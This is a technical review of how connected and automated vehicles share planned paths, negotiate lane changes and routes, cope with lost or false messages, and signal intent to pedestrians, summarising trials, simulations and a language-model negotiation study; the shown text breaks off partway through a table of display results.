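Deployment is uneven. The US communications regulator adopted final rules in November 2024 that let vehicles and roadside units use cellular V2X in the 5.9 gigahertz band, according to ITS International's *C-V2X* (2025). The security company OmniTrust (2026) announced in April that it would supply a system for 750 intersections around Phoenix, initially for traffic-signal priority and safety warnings. Europe has relied mostly on an older technology derived from Wi-Fi, although its rules also permit cellular V2X, and India's regulator opened a consultation only on 30 April 2026, according to Shivam's *V2X explained*. Cellular and Wi-Fi-based radios cannot receive each other's signals directly.

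Broadcasting planned paths is less established than broadcasting positions or hazard warnings. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) notes that the American standard for coordinating manoeuvres makes planned paths optional and that the European standard was still a draft.

### What a plan adds to position and speed

Wang and colleagues tested plan sharing with two cars at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. One car waited to merge while the other approached at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour). A computer in the waiting car repeatedly compared two estimates:

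- *T*₀, the longest time its driver might take to merge and get clear;
- *T*₁, the shortest time in which the other car could arrive.

If *T*₀ was less than *T*₁, the driver could merge ahead of the other car. Otherwise the computer sounded a warning.

A shared plan improves *T*₁. Without a plan, the computer had to assume that the approaching car might accelerate hard to its top speed, which an earlier report of the trial gave as 15 metres per second. A car on cruise control could send a plan that ruled out speeds above about 13.8 metres per second. If the waiting driver needs 7.6 seconds to get clear, the opportunity to merge ends when the approaching car is about 104 metres away with the plan, instead of about 114 metres without it.

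In the trial, when the approaching driver used cruise control, the plan delayed the warning from 2.7 to 3.4 seconds after the start of the run, which gave the merging driver more time. When the approaching driver slowed down instead, the plan delayed the warning from 2.8 to 5.0 seconds. This gain was about three times as large because the car's initial position and speed did not indicate that it would slow down. Plans are therefore most useful when a vehicle is about to do something that its current movement does not indicate, which is often the case near an unexpected obstacle.

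Wang and colleagues repeated the merge with different starting times, and nobody who set off before the warning had a conflict with the approaching car. For safety, the approaching car used the next lane. However, they had derived the plans from recordings of the same manoeuvres, so they knew in advance how the approaching car would behave. The method guarantees a safe merge only if the sender stays within the limits it has announced.

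### Coordinated lane changes in simulation

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues measured the benefit in heavier traffic by simulating five kilometres of motorway with three lanes in each direction. Four-fifths of the vehicles were cars, with an average preferred speed of 120 kilometres per hour, and the rest were lorries, with a preferred speed of 80. The road was clear in one scenario, and in the other a stationary vehicle blocked the right-hand lane, so the vehicles behind it had to change lanes.

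A vehicle asked for help with a lane change if it predicted that changing lanes within five seconds would benefit it, that a vehicle in the next lane would be in the way, and that the change would work if that vehicle braked gently for one second. It sent a request every tenth of a second until the other vehicle replied or one second had passed. An attempt counted as successful if the requesting vehicle completed the lane change as intended.

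Molina-Masegosa and colleagues compared two ways of making these predictions. In the first, the vehicle assumed that its nearest neighbours would keep their current speeds. In the second, it used the plans of the vehicles immediately behind it and of all those up to 500 metres ahead.

| Scenario | Vehicles per kilometre of lane | Success with prediction | Success with shared plans | Failed attempts per vehicle per hour |
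|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 15 | 57% | 85% | 3.1 → 0.7 |
| Clear road | 25 | 41% | 79% | 5.2 → 1.6 |
| Stationary vehicle | 15 | 55% | 85% | 3.6 → 1.0 |
| Stationary vehicle | 25 | 47% | 79% | 5.0 → 1.6 |

With fewer failures, fewer vehicles brake for a lane change that never happens. Successful lane changes also increased, for example from 4.5 to 6.0 per vehicle per hour in dense traffic with the obstacle. Events more than 500 metres ahead caused most of the remaining failures by triggering changes that the plans did not include.

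These figures are close to the most that plan sharing could achieve. The software calculated the "plans" with the same traffic model that moved the simulated vehicles, rather than having each vehicle make a plan and try to keep to it, so the plans were nearly always right. Plan sharing was also compared with a weak alternative, which predicted movement only from a vehicle's current motion. Assuming constant acceleration instead of constant speed made little difference, but modern prediction software can use much more information. Some of the gain may also have come from considering traffic further ahead, which a vehicle could do with ordinary position messages.

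Every simulated vehicle had a radio, few messages got lost, and the rules prevented vehicles from negotiating two lane changes within 500 metres of each other. The stationary vehicle resembles the stopped lorry, but every vehicle responded to it by moving to the middle lane. Nobody got out to direct traffic, and no vehicle reversed out of a blocked gap. The simulation therefore doesn't cover obstacles that drivers struggle to interpret.

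### Trials with several vehicles

At the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, held in the Netherlands in May 2016, university and research teams had vehicles with different control software cooperate by radio. Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Automated Maneuvering at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge*, describe two scenarios. In the first, roadworks closed one lane of a motorway. A roadside transmitter sent two lines of vehicles an instruction to slow to 40 kilometres per hour, and those in the open lane then made gaps for the others. In the second, vehicles reached a T-junction together and had to adjust their speeds to cross without colliding or stopping.

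The trial had no safety incidents and showed that vehicles with different controllers could carry out a joint manoeuvre if they used the same messages. The standard messages of the time were not sufficient, so the organisers extended them. Hardware problems kept one team out for both days and another out for the second day. Every vehicle needed a driver ready to take over if something went wrong, including a loss of radio contact.

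Ploeg and colleagues assumed that every vehicle would cooperate and left mixed traffic for later. According to Applus IDIADA's *The Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge*, the competition's winner was supposed to be the team that best helped the others complete the scenarios. The teams also expected the roadworks, having prepared for them at workshops, and pace cars put the two lines of vehicles in the right starting positions.

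Toyota Motor North America's *Benefits of Intent-sharing for platooning* (2025) reports a smaller test, in which a car on a closed track closely followed a simulated vehicle. The car used about a fifth less power when it received the simulated vehicle's plans, because it could respond more smoothly.

In *Connected Cooperative Control of Autonomous Vehicles During Unexpected Road Situations* (2017), Andersen, Shen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its research centre in Singapore propose that nearby vehicles share their future paths and their estimates of where they and others are. The position estimates become more accurate when several vehicles contribute, and they can help keep the system working when communication fails. Sharing future paths lets the vehicles coordinate their movements and drive more smoothly.

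The car waiting at the lorry can work out from an oncoming car's path when the gap will be free. But only what the oncoming car has detected, such as a queue or people in the road, can help it establish why the lorry has stopped and therefore whether to use the gap at all.

### Sharing routes

Whole routes can help vehicles avoid queuing at the same place. Suppose that an accident closes a main road, and 1,000 vehicles have to choose between two detours during the same hour. Detour A takes 10 minutes when empty and detour B takes 15. Every 50 vehicles on a detour add a minute, so if *a* vehicles take A and *b* take B, the journey times are

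A: 10 + *a*/50 minutes; B: 15 + *b*/50 minutes.

If a navigation service reports that detour A is faster, all 1,000 vehicles take it and the trip lasts 30 minutes. If the service then reports that A takes 30 minutes and detour B takes 15, the next 1,000 vehicles all take B and the trip lasts 35 minutes. With 625 vehicles on A and 375 on B, both detours would take 22.5 minutes.

Vehicles can produce that split by announcing their routes in turn, with each one counting the earlier announcements before it chooses. The first 250 choose A, after which A is no faster than an empty B. The rest alternate between the two, leaving 625 on A and 375 on B. The current journey times were misleading because they did not include the vehicles about to arrive.

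The method can work even if only some vehicles take part, but those vehicles need to account for the rest. Suppose 400 vehicles share their routes while the other 600 all take A. If the 400 count only one another, 325 of them also choose A, which then takes 28.5 minutes while B takes 16.5. If they know about the other 600, only 25 of them choose A, and both detours take 22.5 minutes again.

Research on larger networks suggests the same danger. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) uses a model with two routes to examine how an app's advice can make the network less efficient when some drivers follow it. *Re-routing game* (2024) finds that models of the average driver can be badly wrong because they ignore the strong correlation between drivers' reactions to the same conditions.

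Drivers may also reject the advice. The split with the lowest average journey time puts about 560 vehicles on A, but drivers on B then take about two and a half minutes longer than those on A, so they have a reason to switch. *The Futility of Being Selfish* (2020) simulated this kind of switching on networks including England's main roads. As more drivers abandoned coordinated routes to save themselves time, the average travel cost across all drivers rose.

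When a road closes suddenly, there may also be nobody who knows how much traffic a detour can take. If B includes a narrow bridge that normally carries 50 vehicles an hour, sending 375 over it may be a mistake even though every vehicle has announced its route accurately.

### Missing, outdated and lost plans

Most road users have no radio that could send a plan. If 30% of vehicles share plans and a driverless car needs plans from the four vehicles around it, it will have all four less than 1% of the time. If 90% share plans, it will have all four about two-thirds of the time. *Evaluating Redundancy Mitigation in Vulnerable Road User Awareness Messages for Bicycles* (2025) describes a standard message for pedestrians, cyclists and even animals, but someone has to carry or fit a device that sends it.

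Equipped vehicles and roadside sensors can report people who have no device. *Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (2026) describes a working system in which fixed sensors broadcast the objects they detect to a robot, which also receives messages from a Volkswagen and roadworks warnings from another vehicle. The robot's own messages classify it as a pedestrian because the standard has no category for robots. Fixed sensors cover only the places where they are installed, but a lorry can break down anywhere. They can detect where a person is but not what that person intends to do. External displays would not help with that, because they communicate only from the vehicle to the person.

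Plans can also change after a vehicle has sent them. A car may announce that it will wait behind the lorry and then pull out because the driver has waved it on. In *Experimental Validation of Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering*, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) give every plan an expiry time. After that, the receiver again assumes the sender might do the worst thing it physically can. The sender can also send an update whenever its plan changes significantly, as in Molina-Masegosa and colleagues' simulation.

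Neither measure protects a receiver that acts before the correction arrives. A shorter expiry time reduces the danger but makes plans less useful. In a simulated merge from a stop sign, Wang and colleagues found that the warning came after 3.1 seconds without plans, 4.3 seconds with five-second plans and 5.2 seconds with ten-second plans. A ten-second plan is less likely to last its full length in an unfamiliar situation, because vehicles keep revising their plans as they learn more.

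Messages can also fail to arrive, especially when many vehicles use the same channel. The higher density in the motorway simulation is 150 vehicles per kilometre. If all 150 send a 431-byte plan ten times a second, they produce about 5.2 million bits per second. The older, Wi-Fi-based radios typically share a channel that carries about 6 million bits per second, and it must also carry position messages, hazard warnings and security data. The 51-byte format reduces the load from plans to about 0.6 million bits per second.

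Losing a single message matters less when cars repeat their plans often. When cars in Wang and colleagues' simulations sent a five-second plan every tenth of a second, the benefit stayed almost constant until fewer than 20% of messages arrived. At 20%, the chance of losing every message for two seconds is about 1% (0.8²⁰). This holds only if losses are independent, but a lorry or a bridge between two cars may block several messages in a row. The road tests used only one sender and one receiver, so they measured the effect of distance and obstructions but not of a crowded channel.

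Each extra repetition also takes up channel capacity that other vehicles need. Vehicles can save capacity by sending a plan only when it changes, which works well in steady traffic. But after a crash or a power cut, all the vehicles change their plans at once, so the channel is busiest when the messages matter most.

### Faulty and dishonest senders

A message may be false because the sender has a broken sensor or because its owner gains from the falsehood. In the game of chicken at the gap, a car gets to go first if it convinces the other car that it will. Its maker therefore has a reason to program it to announce that it will go first, even if it would actually yield. A resident who wants a quieter street could report a false hazard there and divert hundreds of vehicles onto another road.

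The usual protection is a digital signature, which shows that a message came from a device with valid credentials and that nobody has altered it. OmniTrust's system for Phoenix uses these signatures and restricts some functions, such as signal priority, to approved users. A signature does not show that the message is true, because a car with a misaligned camera or with software that an attacker has taken over still has valid credentials. The issuing authority can withdraw the credentials, but only after someone detects the problem.

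A receiver can compare a message with what its own sensors detect. If a car's message places it in the left lane but the camera shows it in the right one, the receiver should ignore the car's plan. The receiver can't do this check for objects out of view, where radio is most useful. It is also hard to judge a sender by its record, because vehicles periodically change their identifiers to hinder tracking.

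As with overrides, a receiver can require stronger evidence for messages that would justify a riskier action. A car would then not cross the centre line on an unconfirmed report that the road is clear, but a false warning could still hold up traffic.

### Honest messages about a misread scene

A vehicle can also misjudge a situation with high confidence and broadcast a plan it can't carry out. Suppose the car behind the lorry classifies the lorry as broken down, when it is the last vehicle in a queue. The car announces that it will pull out in three seconds and return to its lane eight seconds later. The message is recent, correctly signed and received without errors, but the queue has no gap for the car to return to, so it stops in the oncoming lane.

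The first part of the plan is still useful because the car does pull out after three seconds, and an oncoming driver who receives the message can brake. The second part is wrong because it depends on the road as well as on what the car tries to do. The message does not distinguish between the two parts. Software with high confidence in its interpretation may also broadcast narrow limits, and receivers can act on these with the smallest safety margin, as the merging driver did at Mcity.

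Other vehicles may then build the mistake into their own plans. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each vehicle uses the plans it receives to improve its predictions, then broadcasts a new plan based on those predictions. They expect this to make everyone's plans more accurate, and it should if the first plans are sound. But if the first car has misread the queue, the car behind may plan to follow it, and an oncoming car may plan to speed up again after eight seconds. The three plans would then be compatible with each other, even though they all depend on the first car's mistake.

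If vehicles share their detections as well as their plans, the car may be able to correct its mistake. An oncoming vehicle that has just passed the queue could send the positions of the vehicles in it, and the car could cancel its manoeuvre before pulling out. This requires an equipped vehicle in the right place, and the car's software must give that vehicle's report enough weight. Adding a confidence score to the plan would help much less, because the software that misread the scene would also calculate the score.

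## Negotiating priority and constraints

Broadcasting a plan does not oblige other vehicles to make room. If the car behind the lorry announces that it will pull out and an oncoming car announces that it will keep going, each has accurate information about the other, but one still has to change its plan. They can settle which one by exchanging messages or by reacting to each other's movements. A vehicle may also have to negotiate with its passenger when a closed road makes the requested trip impossible.

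### A lane change, message by message

SAE International published J3186, its standard for manoeuvre coordination, in March 2023. ETSI, a European standards body, had a draft of its own version, TS 103 561, in January 2025. Both set out principles, message types and typical uses, such as lane changes and merges, but leave many design decisions open. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) fills in the details for a motorway lane change.

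In ordinary driving, each vehicle broadcasts its plan for the next few seconds at least once a second. A vehicle that wants to change lanes (the *requester*) looks for a vehicle in the next lane that could make room (the *partner*). As in the group's simulations of shared plans, it asks only if changing lanes would benefit it and it needs help to do so. Neither vehicle may have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. The exchange has up to five parts:

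1. *Request.* The requester sends a request every tenth of a second. Each request identifies both vehicles and the manoeuvre, and gives the intended finishing time, which is at most five seconds away.
2. *Acceptance or refusal.* A partner that agrees sends an acceptance every tenth of a second. One that declines simply carries on broadcasting its own plan, which counts as a refusal.
3. *Execution.* Once an acceptance arrives, the requester starts sending confirmations. The partner makes room only after it receives one. It brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second, holds its new speed and sends status messages. The requester changes lanes when the gap is large enough and the change is still safe and useful.
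4. *Completion.* The requester goes back to broadcasting its plan, which releases the partner.
5. *Cancellation.* If the requester no longer has a reason to change lanes, it sends cancellations until the partner answers with an ordinary plan.

The negotiation expires if the vehicles have not agreed within one second. The manoeuvre expires three seconds after its intended finish, so the whole exchange lasts at most eight seconds.

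Suppose a lorry has broken down in the right-hand lane of a motorway, and a car in that lane sends a request for a car in the middle lane to make room. The middle-lane car's first message accepting the request never arrives.

| Time | Requester | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Sends a request | Receives it and decides to accept |
| 0.1 s | Has no answer, so repeats the request | Sends an acceptance, which gets lost |
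| 0.2 s | Repeats the request | Sends the acceptance again, and it arrives |
| 0.3 s | Sends a confirmation | Receives it and starts braking |
| 1.3 s | Keeps confirming and checks the gap | Stops braking and holds its speed |
| 4.5 s | Changes lanes | Still holds its speed |
| 5.0 s | Broadcasts its plan again | Receives the plan and drives normally |

The partner slows by 2 metres per second. It falls back one metre while braking and two metres every second after that, which adds about seven metres to the gap by the time the requester moves.

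A lost acceptance causes a delay of only a tenth of a second. If no acceptance gets through, the requester gives up after one second, and the partner never brakes because it has received no confirmation. A lost confirmation is more of a problem because the requester treats the agreement as settled and the partner does not. But the partner's time limit soon runs out, and the next ordinary plan it sends ends the requester's attempt. If that message is also lost, the requester finds no suitable gap and stays in its lane. The design can tolerate lost messages because, even with an agreement, the requester must detect that the space is there before it moves.

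### Choosing whom to ask

When a vehicle wants to change lanes, the obvious vehicle to ask for room is the one immediately behind the desired gap, but it may be travelling too fast to make room without braking hard. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the requester consider up to four vehicles in the next lane, starting with the nearest. If the nearest cannot help, the one behind it can slow down early. The nearest vehicle then passes, and the requester moves in behind it.

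In motorway simulations, 70% to 80% of requests went to the nearest vehicle and 20% to 30% to the next one back. The third vehicle received about 0.5% and the fourth none. A stationary obstacle in the right-hand lane raised the third vehicle's share only to about 1%, because a gap that opens so far back rarely reaches the requester within the five seconds the plans cover. The success rate stayed about the same, although an agreement with a more distant vehicle also depends on what the vehicles in between do. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having one alternative vehicle to ask.

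Vehicles could also leave the decision to a central system, as in *MIND-CAVs* (2026). In simulated conflicts between opposing lane changes, vehicles finished in an average of 39 seconds under central arbitration, compared with 46 seconds under a first-come, first-served rule. When vehicles had to cross lanes to reach an exit, central arbitration reduced the average number of times they left too small a gap from 1.2 to 0.2. A central arbiter can resolve conflicts among many vehicles at once, but it needs a working link to all of them, which it may not have during a power cut.

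### When the situation changes after the agreement

An agreement to change lanes depends on a prediction of the next few seconds, which may be wrong. A vehicle ahead may brake, or the faster lane may slow down. If the vehicles cannot cancel the agreement, they may stay committed to a pointless manoeuvre until it expires. One vehicle then keeps open a gap that the other will not use, and neither can make an agreement with anyone else.

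J3186 includes cancellation but lets implementers decide when and how to trigger it. In Molina-Masegosa and colleagues' design, the requester cancels as soon as it no longer has a reason to change lanes. The partner must stop making room and answer within a tenth of a second. A lost cancellation does little harm, because the requester repeats it and the partner keeps the gap open only slightly longer.

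The simulations covered traffic with 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometre of lane. Cancellation halved the average duration of unsuccessful lane-change attempts. In medium and dense traffic, this gave vehicles time for 20% to 30% more attempts, but successful lane changes rose by only 5% to 7%, so most of the additional attempts were also unsuccessful. Cancelled attempts even outnumbered the failures that had occurred without cancellation. One reason is that in unstable traffic the advantage of changing lanes can disappear and return within seconds, so the rule may cancel some manoeuvres that would have worked.

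These results are about efficiency, not crashes. As in the simulations of shared plans, the predictions were close to the best possible, and the only unexpected events were changes in traffic.

Cancellation could still be the most useful part of the protocol in a new situation, because a vehicle can cancel without understanding what has gone wrong. If it detects an object it can't identify in the gap, it only has to recognise that the agreed plan no longer works. This would require a broader trigger than the simulation's, which responds only when the requester loses its reason to change lanes.

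The design also allows only the requester to cancel. At the stopped lorry, the partner, an oncoming car, may need to withdraw, for example if an ambulance comes up behind it after it has agreed to wait. The partner can safely withdraw while the requester is still behind the lorry, but once the requester has pulled into the oncoming lane, the partner has to keep waiting until the lane is clear. A protocol for this street would have to define the point after which the partner may not withdraw, and both vehicles would need to agree on whether they had reached it.

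### Negotiating in ordinary language

Fixed messages are of little use to human drivers and can express only what the protocol's designers anticipated. In *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (2025) and an expanded version, *CoopReflect* (2026), Cui, Tang and colleagues tested whether vehicles could negotiate in English. They built TalkingVehiclesGym, a driving simulation with accident-prone tasks. Every half second, a language model in each car receives a written description of what the car can detect, along with any messages from other cars. It then chooses a command, such as "go", "stop" or "change to the left lane", and can write a message.

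Two of the six tasks closely resemble the stopped-lorry problem. In both, a car has to use the oncoming lane to pass a broken-down truck. In one, the truck can report oncoming traffic, but the oncoming car has no radio. In the other, the truck has no radio, but the oncoming car can negotiate.

The cars initially used *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step before deciding, and they coordinated poorly. Some messages did not make clear what the sender needed. Others would have made sense to a person, but the receiving car did not act on them.

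Cui and colleagues then had the models learn from their failures. After a run failed because of poor cooperation, each model reviewed four moments from its own record, mainly from just before a collision or standstill. One model proposed a joint strategy, the others suggested changes, and each wrote a summary for itself. The software added this summary to the model's instructions in later runs but did not change the model itself. Training lasted up to 60 runs per task. For comparison, other models reviewed their own records without discussion.

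| Task | Chain-of-thought, no messages | Chain-of-thought with messages | Individual review with messages | Group debriefing with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a truck that reports traffic | 0% | 4% | 34% | 94% |
| Cross when another car runs a red light | 7% | 39% | 48% | 93% |
| Turn left with a blocked view | 7% | 14% | 48% | 92% |
| Pass a truck by negotiating with an oncoming car | 7% | 12% | 43% | 96% |
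| Merge onto a motorway | 0% | 33% | 80% | 93% |
| Leave a motorway | 66% | 47% | 46% | 81% |

The figures are success rates over 90 test runs in dangerous versions of the tasks. Group debriefing had the highest success rate in every task. In the negotiation over passing the truck, it reduced the collision rate from 88% to 3%.

Messages sometimes made driving worse. When models reviewed their records individually, cars left the motorway successfully 67% of the time without messages and 46% with them. When cars merged from random starting positions, those trained by group debriefing succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 91% for a method that used no messages.

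After debriefing, the models sometimes converged on short messages such as "hold" and "go" because they had trouble interpreting longer ones. This weakens the case for ordinary language, since a fixed protocol can convey the same messages, although ordinary words have the advantage that a human driver would understand them.

The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, needed about ten seconds for each half-second decision. Cui and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate its successful runs, which cut the time to between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds. In the task where the truck reports traffic, the small model had no collisions and passed the truck in 83% of the dangerous runs. But in the safe version of the task, it passed in only 14% of runs, usually staying stuck behind the truck even though the road was clear.

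The experiments assumed that every car perceived its surroundings accurately and sent honest messages, and no human drivers took part. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than current models, which may coordinate better without special training. An earlier system, described in *Towards Interactive and Learnable Cooperative Driving Automation* (2024), likewise did better at merges and intersections when its language models could negotiate, but some conflicts remained unresolved.

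### Negotiating by movement alone

Drivers on narrow streets usually negotiate without sending messages. In *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021) simulated two cars approaching each other on a street with parked cars on both sides. One has to pull into a gap so the other can pass. Neither has priority or knows how cooperative the other is. The cars keep moving and can respond to each other several times a second, unlike the players in a simple game of chicken.

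Every 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, each car chooses whether to drive on at up to 8 metres per second, pull over or stop in the lane. Killing and colleagues trained the software by *self-play*, in which it practises against itself and learns by trial and error. When the cars are within 80 metres of each other, each receives a reward of

[(1 − *c*) × own speed + *c* × other car's speed] / 10,

where *c* is its cooperativeness, from 0 to 0.5. Suppose one car drives at 8 metres per second while the other waits. A car with *c* = 0 gets 0.8 if it is the one driving and nothing if it is the one waiting, while a car with *c* = 0.5 gets 0.4 either way. At *c* = 0.3, driving is worth 0.56 and waiting 0.24, so the car prefers to go first but still benefits from letting the other through. A car also gains 8 points for getting through, and loses 3 for running out of time and at least 3 for a collision.

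Self-play can be unstable because the opponent changes as it learns. Killing and colleagues addressed this with two neural networks. One chooses the car's actions using only what the car's sensors detect. The other, used only during training, evaluates those actions and also receives the opponent's cooperativeness, steering and acceleration. Training also started with six parked cars on each side of the street and later included streets with seven or eight, which have fewer gaps.

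The trained cars both got through in 99.1% of encounters, averaged over different combinations of cooperativeness. A simple rule, under which a car pulled over when the other came within 90 metres, succeeded in 89.1%. A more sophisticated rule, which calculated the furthest gap each car could reach, succeeded in 96.4%. The rules failed mostly when the cars were in nearly symmetrical positions and had the same options. The trained software could usually resolve these cases, even against an identical opponent, probably because it responded to small details of the other car's movement.

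The success rate stayed at 99.1% when the cars met opponents from separate training runs. This is encouraging, but those opponents had learned by the same method in the same simulated street. A human driver might reverse, wave or refuse to move because a van is close behind. Killing and colleagues had tested the software only in simulation (Aupperlee, 2021, *CMU Researchers Develop Algorithm to Help Autonomous Vehicles Navigate Busy Streets*). About one encounter in 110 still failed, which would be too often for a real street if many of those failures were collisions.

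Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested narrow-lane negotiation in the real world as well as in simulation. Their software changes the car's driving style by adjusting how far ahead it predicts, and it outperformed a common alternative. *CoPark* (2026) applied self-play to parking. A car entering a space learned to back out to let another car leave, although the training did not specifically reward this. It succeeded in 70% to 85% of tests, depending on the setting and on how the other car reacted.

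A vehicle's movements are ambiguous when something unusual is happening. An oncoming car that stops short of the lorry may have stopped for someone lying in the road, but software trained only in the simulated street would probably interpret the stop as yielding.

### Negotiating with the passenger

Sometimes a vehicle cannot complete a trip as requested. Brian Williams's group at MIT developed systems that find out why a plan has failed and work out a change with the user. *New research could let vehicles, robots collaborate with humans* (Knight, 2013) describes a person who wants to pick up a Chinese takeaway and be home in 30 minutes. The road past the restaurant is closed, so the car explains that the plan won't work and suggests other restaurants. The person chooses a Korean one.

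Some illustrative times show how this works. With the road open, the drive to the Chinese restaurant takes 12 minutes, the stop 8 and the drive home 9, a total of 29. The closure adds 7 minutes to the first drive. The system subtracts each necessary duration from the time allowed:

30 − 19 − 8 − 9 = −6.

The negative result means that the plan is six minutes short because these four requirements cannot all be met at once. The system calls such a set of requirements a *conflict* and looks for the least disruptive way to bring the total up to zero. It cannot open the road, but it can ask the user to accept a later arrival or a different restaurant.

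Suppose the user values the Chinese meal at 10 points and a Korean one at 7, and loses one point for each minute of lateness. The Chinese meal would make the user six minutes late, which reduces its score to 4, so the system suggests a Korean restaurant on another road that would get the user home in 29 minutes. If the user insists on Chinese food, the system treats this as a new requirement and proposes arriving six minutes late. If the penalty were only a quarter of a point per minute, the late Chinese meal would score 8.5 and the system would have suggested it first.

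Yu, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation*, describe the full method, which weakens requirements as little as possible instead of dropping them. In their main example, a scientist has booked a robotic submarine for 180 minutes, but surveying the preferred pair of sites would take 191. Shortening the first survey carries a penalty of one point per minute, while extending the mission by *x* minutes carries a penalty of 0.1*x*² points. Each additional minute of extension therefore adds about 0.2*x* points, which is less than one point until *x* reaches 5, so the solution with the smallest penalty is to extend the mission by 5 minutes and shorten the survey by 6. When the scientist refuses to extend the mission, the system proposes a different second site and cuts 2.5 minutes from each survey.

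Durations are often uncertain, especially when something unexpected has happened. If a train takes between 30 and 45 minutes, nobody can guarantee it will get a passenger home in 40. The system can then ask the user to accept a higher risk of being late, as well as a later arrival. Allowing for uncertainty makes the calculation much harder. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the system solved 1,589 of 2,400 problems within 30 seconds when it treated every duration as known. When it allowed for a range of durations, it solved 695 if the schedule could adapt along the way and 430 if the schedule was fixed in advance.

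The search can also go beyond the options in the original request. *Resolving Over-constrained Conditional Temporal Problems Using Semantically Similar Alternatives* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that can change the description of what the user wants, for example from "Korean restaurant" to "Chinese restaurant". It searches a database for places that fit the new description and ranks the changes by how similar the two descriptions are. Nine people used it to plan everyday tasks. It found a solution in 52 of 54 sessions, compared with 43 for a version that could only adjust times. The study was small, but it suggests that looking for new options can be more useful than only adjusting the timing of the original ones.

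### Options and constraints that are missing

Even this system can suggest only what its database and categories allow. It can swap one cuisine for another, but it will not suggest that a neighbour collect the food unless someone has added neighbours as an option.

Negotiations between vehicles have the same limitation. At the lorry, the best solution may be for the oncoming car to reverse 20 metres into a driveway. The cars in the narrow-street simulation could drive on, pull over or stop, but they could not reverse, so they could not reach this solution. Ordinary language helps only partly, because a car could correctly interpret the message "please back into the driveway" and still have no command for doing it.

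Missing constraints are more dangerous than missing options, because the parties can reach an agreement without noticing that anything is wrong. If two cars meet where a fire crew has laid a hose across the road, and neither car's software has a rule against driving over hoses, they may agree on who goes first, exchange every confirmation correctly and both drive over the hose. A firefighter or a remote assistant could supply the missing rule if they notice the problem in time and the cars can act on what they are told.

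## Experiments on showing intent to people

Most people on the street can't receive the radio messages that driverless cars use to coordinate who goes first, so they have to judge what a car will do from its movement and any external display. Human drivers can also nod or wave. Researchers still disagree about whether driverless cars need a substitute for these gestures, as Eisele notes in *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (2025).

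### Movement as a signal

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, has studied how drivers communicate through movement. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) says they combine gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency. A driver who slows down early is offering to let a pedestrian cross. Stopping well short of the crossing makes the offer clearer, and edging forward is a request to go first.

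When a car starts braking affects how soon a pedestrian can recognise its offer to yield. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and 24 metres if it brakes twice as hard. The gentler braking therefore starts 24 metres further back and 1.7 seconds earlier. But it is also harder to notice, because after one second the car is still doing 43 kilometres per hour, and pedestrians often misjudge the speed of approaching vehicles.

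People also misread a car's movements. *External human–machine interfaces*, a review by de Winter and Dodou (2022), describes an experiment in which an automated car crept forward as a human driver might. Pedestrians could take this for a driver's mistake or for something the software was meant to do. In another experiment, 1,104 people watched animated clips of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to show that it would stop. A shift towards the pedestrian made people somewhat more likely to expect a stop, but few understood it as a signal, and many thought the car was steering round them or had a fault. Designers who rely on movement alone therefore have to choose movements that people already understand. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown says computers struggle with the way people use speed to show their intentions.

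### What displays show

By mid-2019, researchers and manufacturers had proposed at least 70 designs for external displays. Some used a band of lights that pulsed when the car was giving way, or a brake light on the front. Others used text, a smiling face, moving eyes, speech or images projected onto the road. People who know the language can understand text at once, but they have to look straight at it. They can notice a light from the corner of an eye, but they have to learn what it means, and in several studies people mistook light displays for sensors. Designers often choose cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic, although some shades look like green. The international guidance from 2018 makes only one recommendation about how a display should look, which is that it should be consistent with the vehicle's existing signals.

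The wording of a display also matters. It can state the car's own action ("giving way") or tell the pedestrian what to do ("walk"). De Winter and Dodou report that people process instructions quickly and find them relatively unambiguous, but the car may be unable to detect whether an instruction is safe to follow. Suppose a driverless car stops behind the lorry and shows "walk" to a woman on the kerb. She steps out past the lorry and into the path of an oncoming van that was hidden from both her and the car's sensors. "Giving way" would still have been true, and it would have left the decision to her.

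Most experts and the international guidance therefore advise against instructions. Britain's Highway Code has a similar rule for human drivers, who should not wave, flash their lights or sound the horn to invite pedestrians across a zebra crossing. Some messages are ambiguous, such as "GO" on the front of a car, which people may read as an instruction to go or as a sign that the car is about to.

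A display can also show that the car is driving itself or that it has detected someone. In one virtual-reality experiment, a car displayed "I SEE YOU" in response to a pedestrian's hand gesture, and the pedestrian could stop gesturing sooner.

### Field studies with a hidden driver

The largest recent street experiment on showing intent found that most pedestrians decided to cross before they noticed the car's display. In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) drove a Nissan Leaf round the University of Nottingham campus with the driver disguised as a car seat. A colleague in the back, who looked like a passenger, operated the displays. The car gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. Cameras recorded 520 pedestrians, and 64 people answered a survey.

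| Display | Respondents who found it clear | Average length of a look at the car |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling face with "I am giving way" | 15 of 23 | 2.9 seconds |
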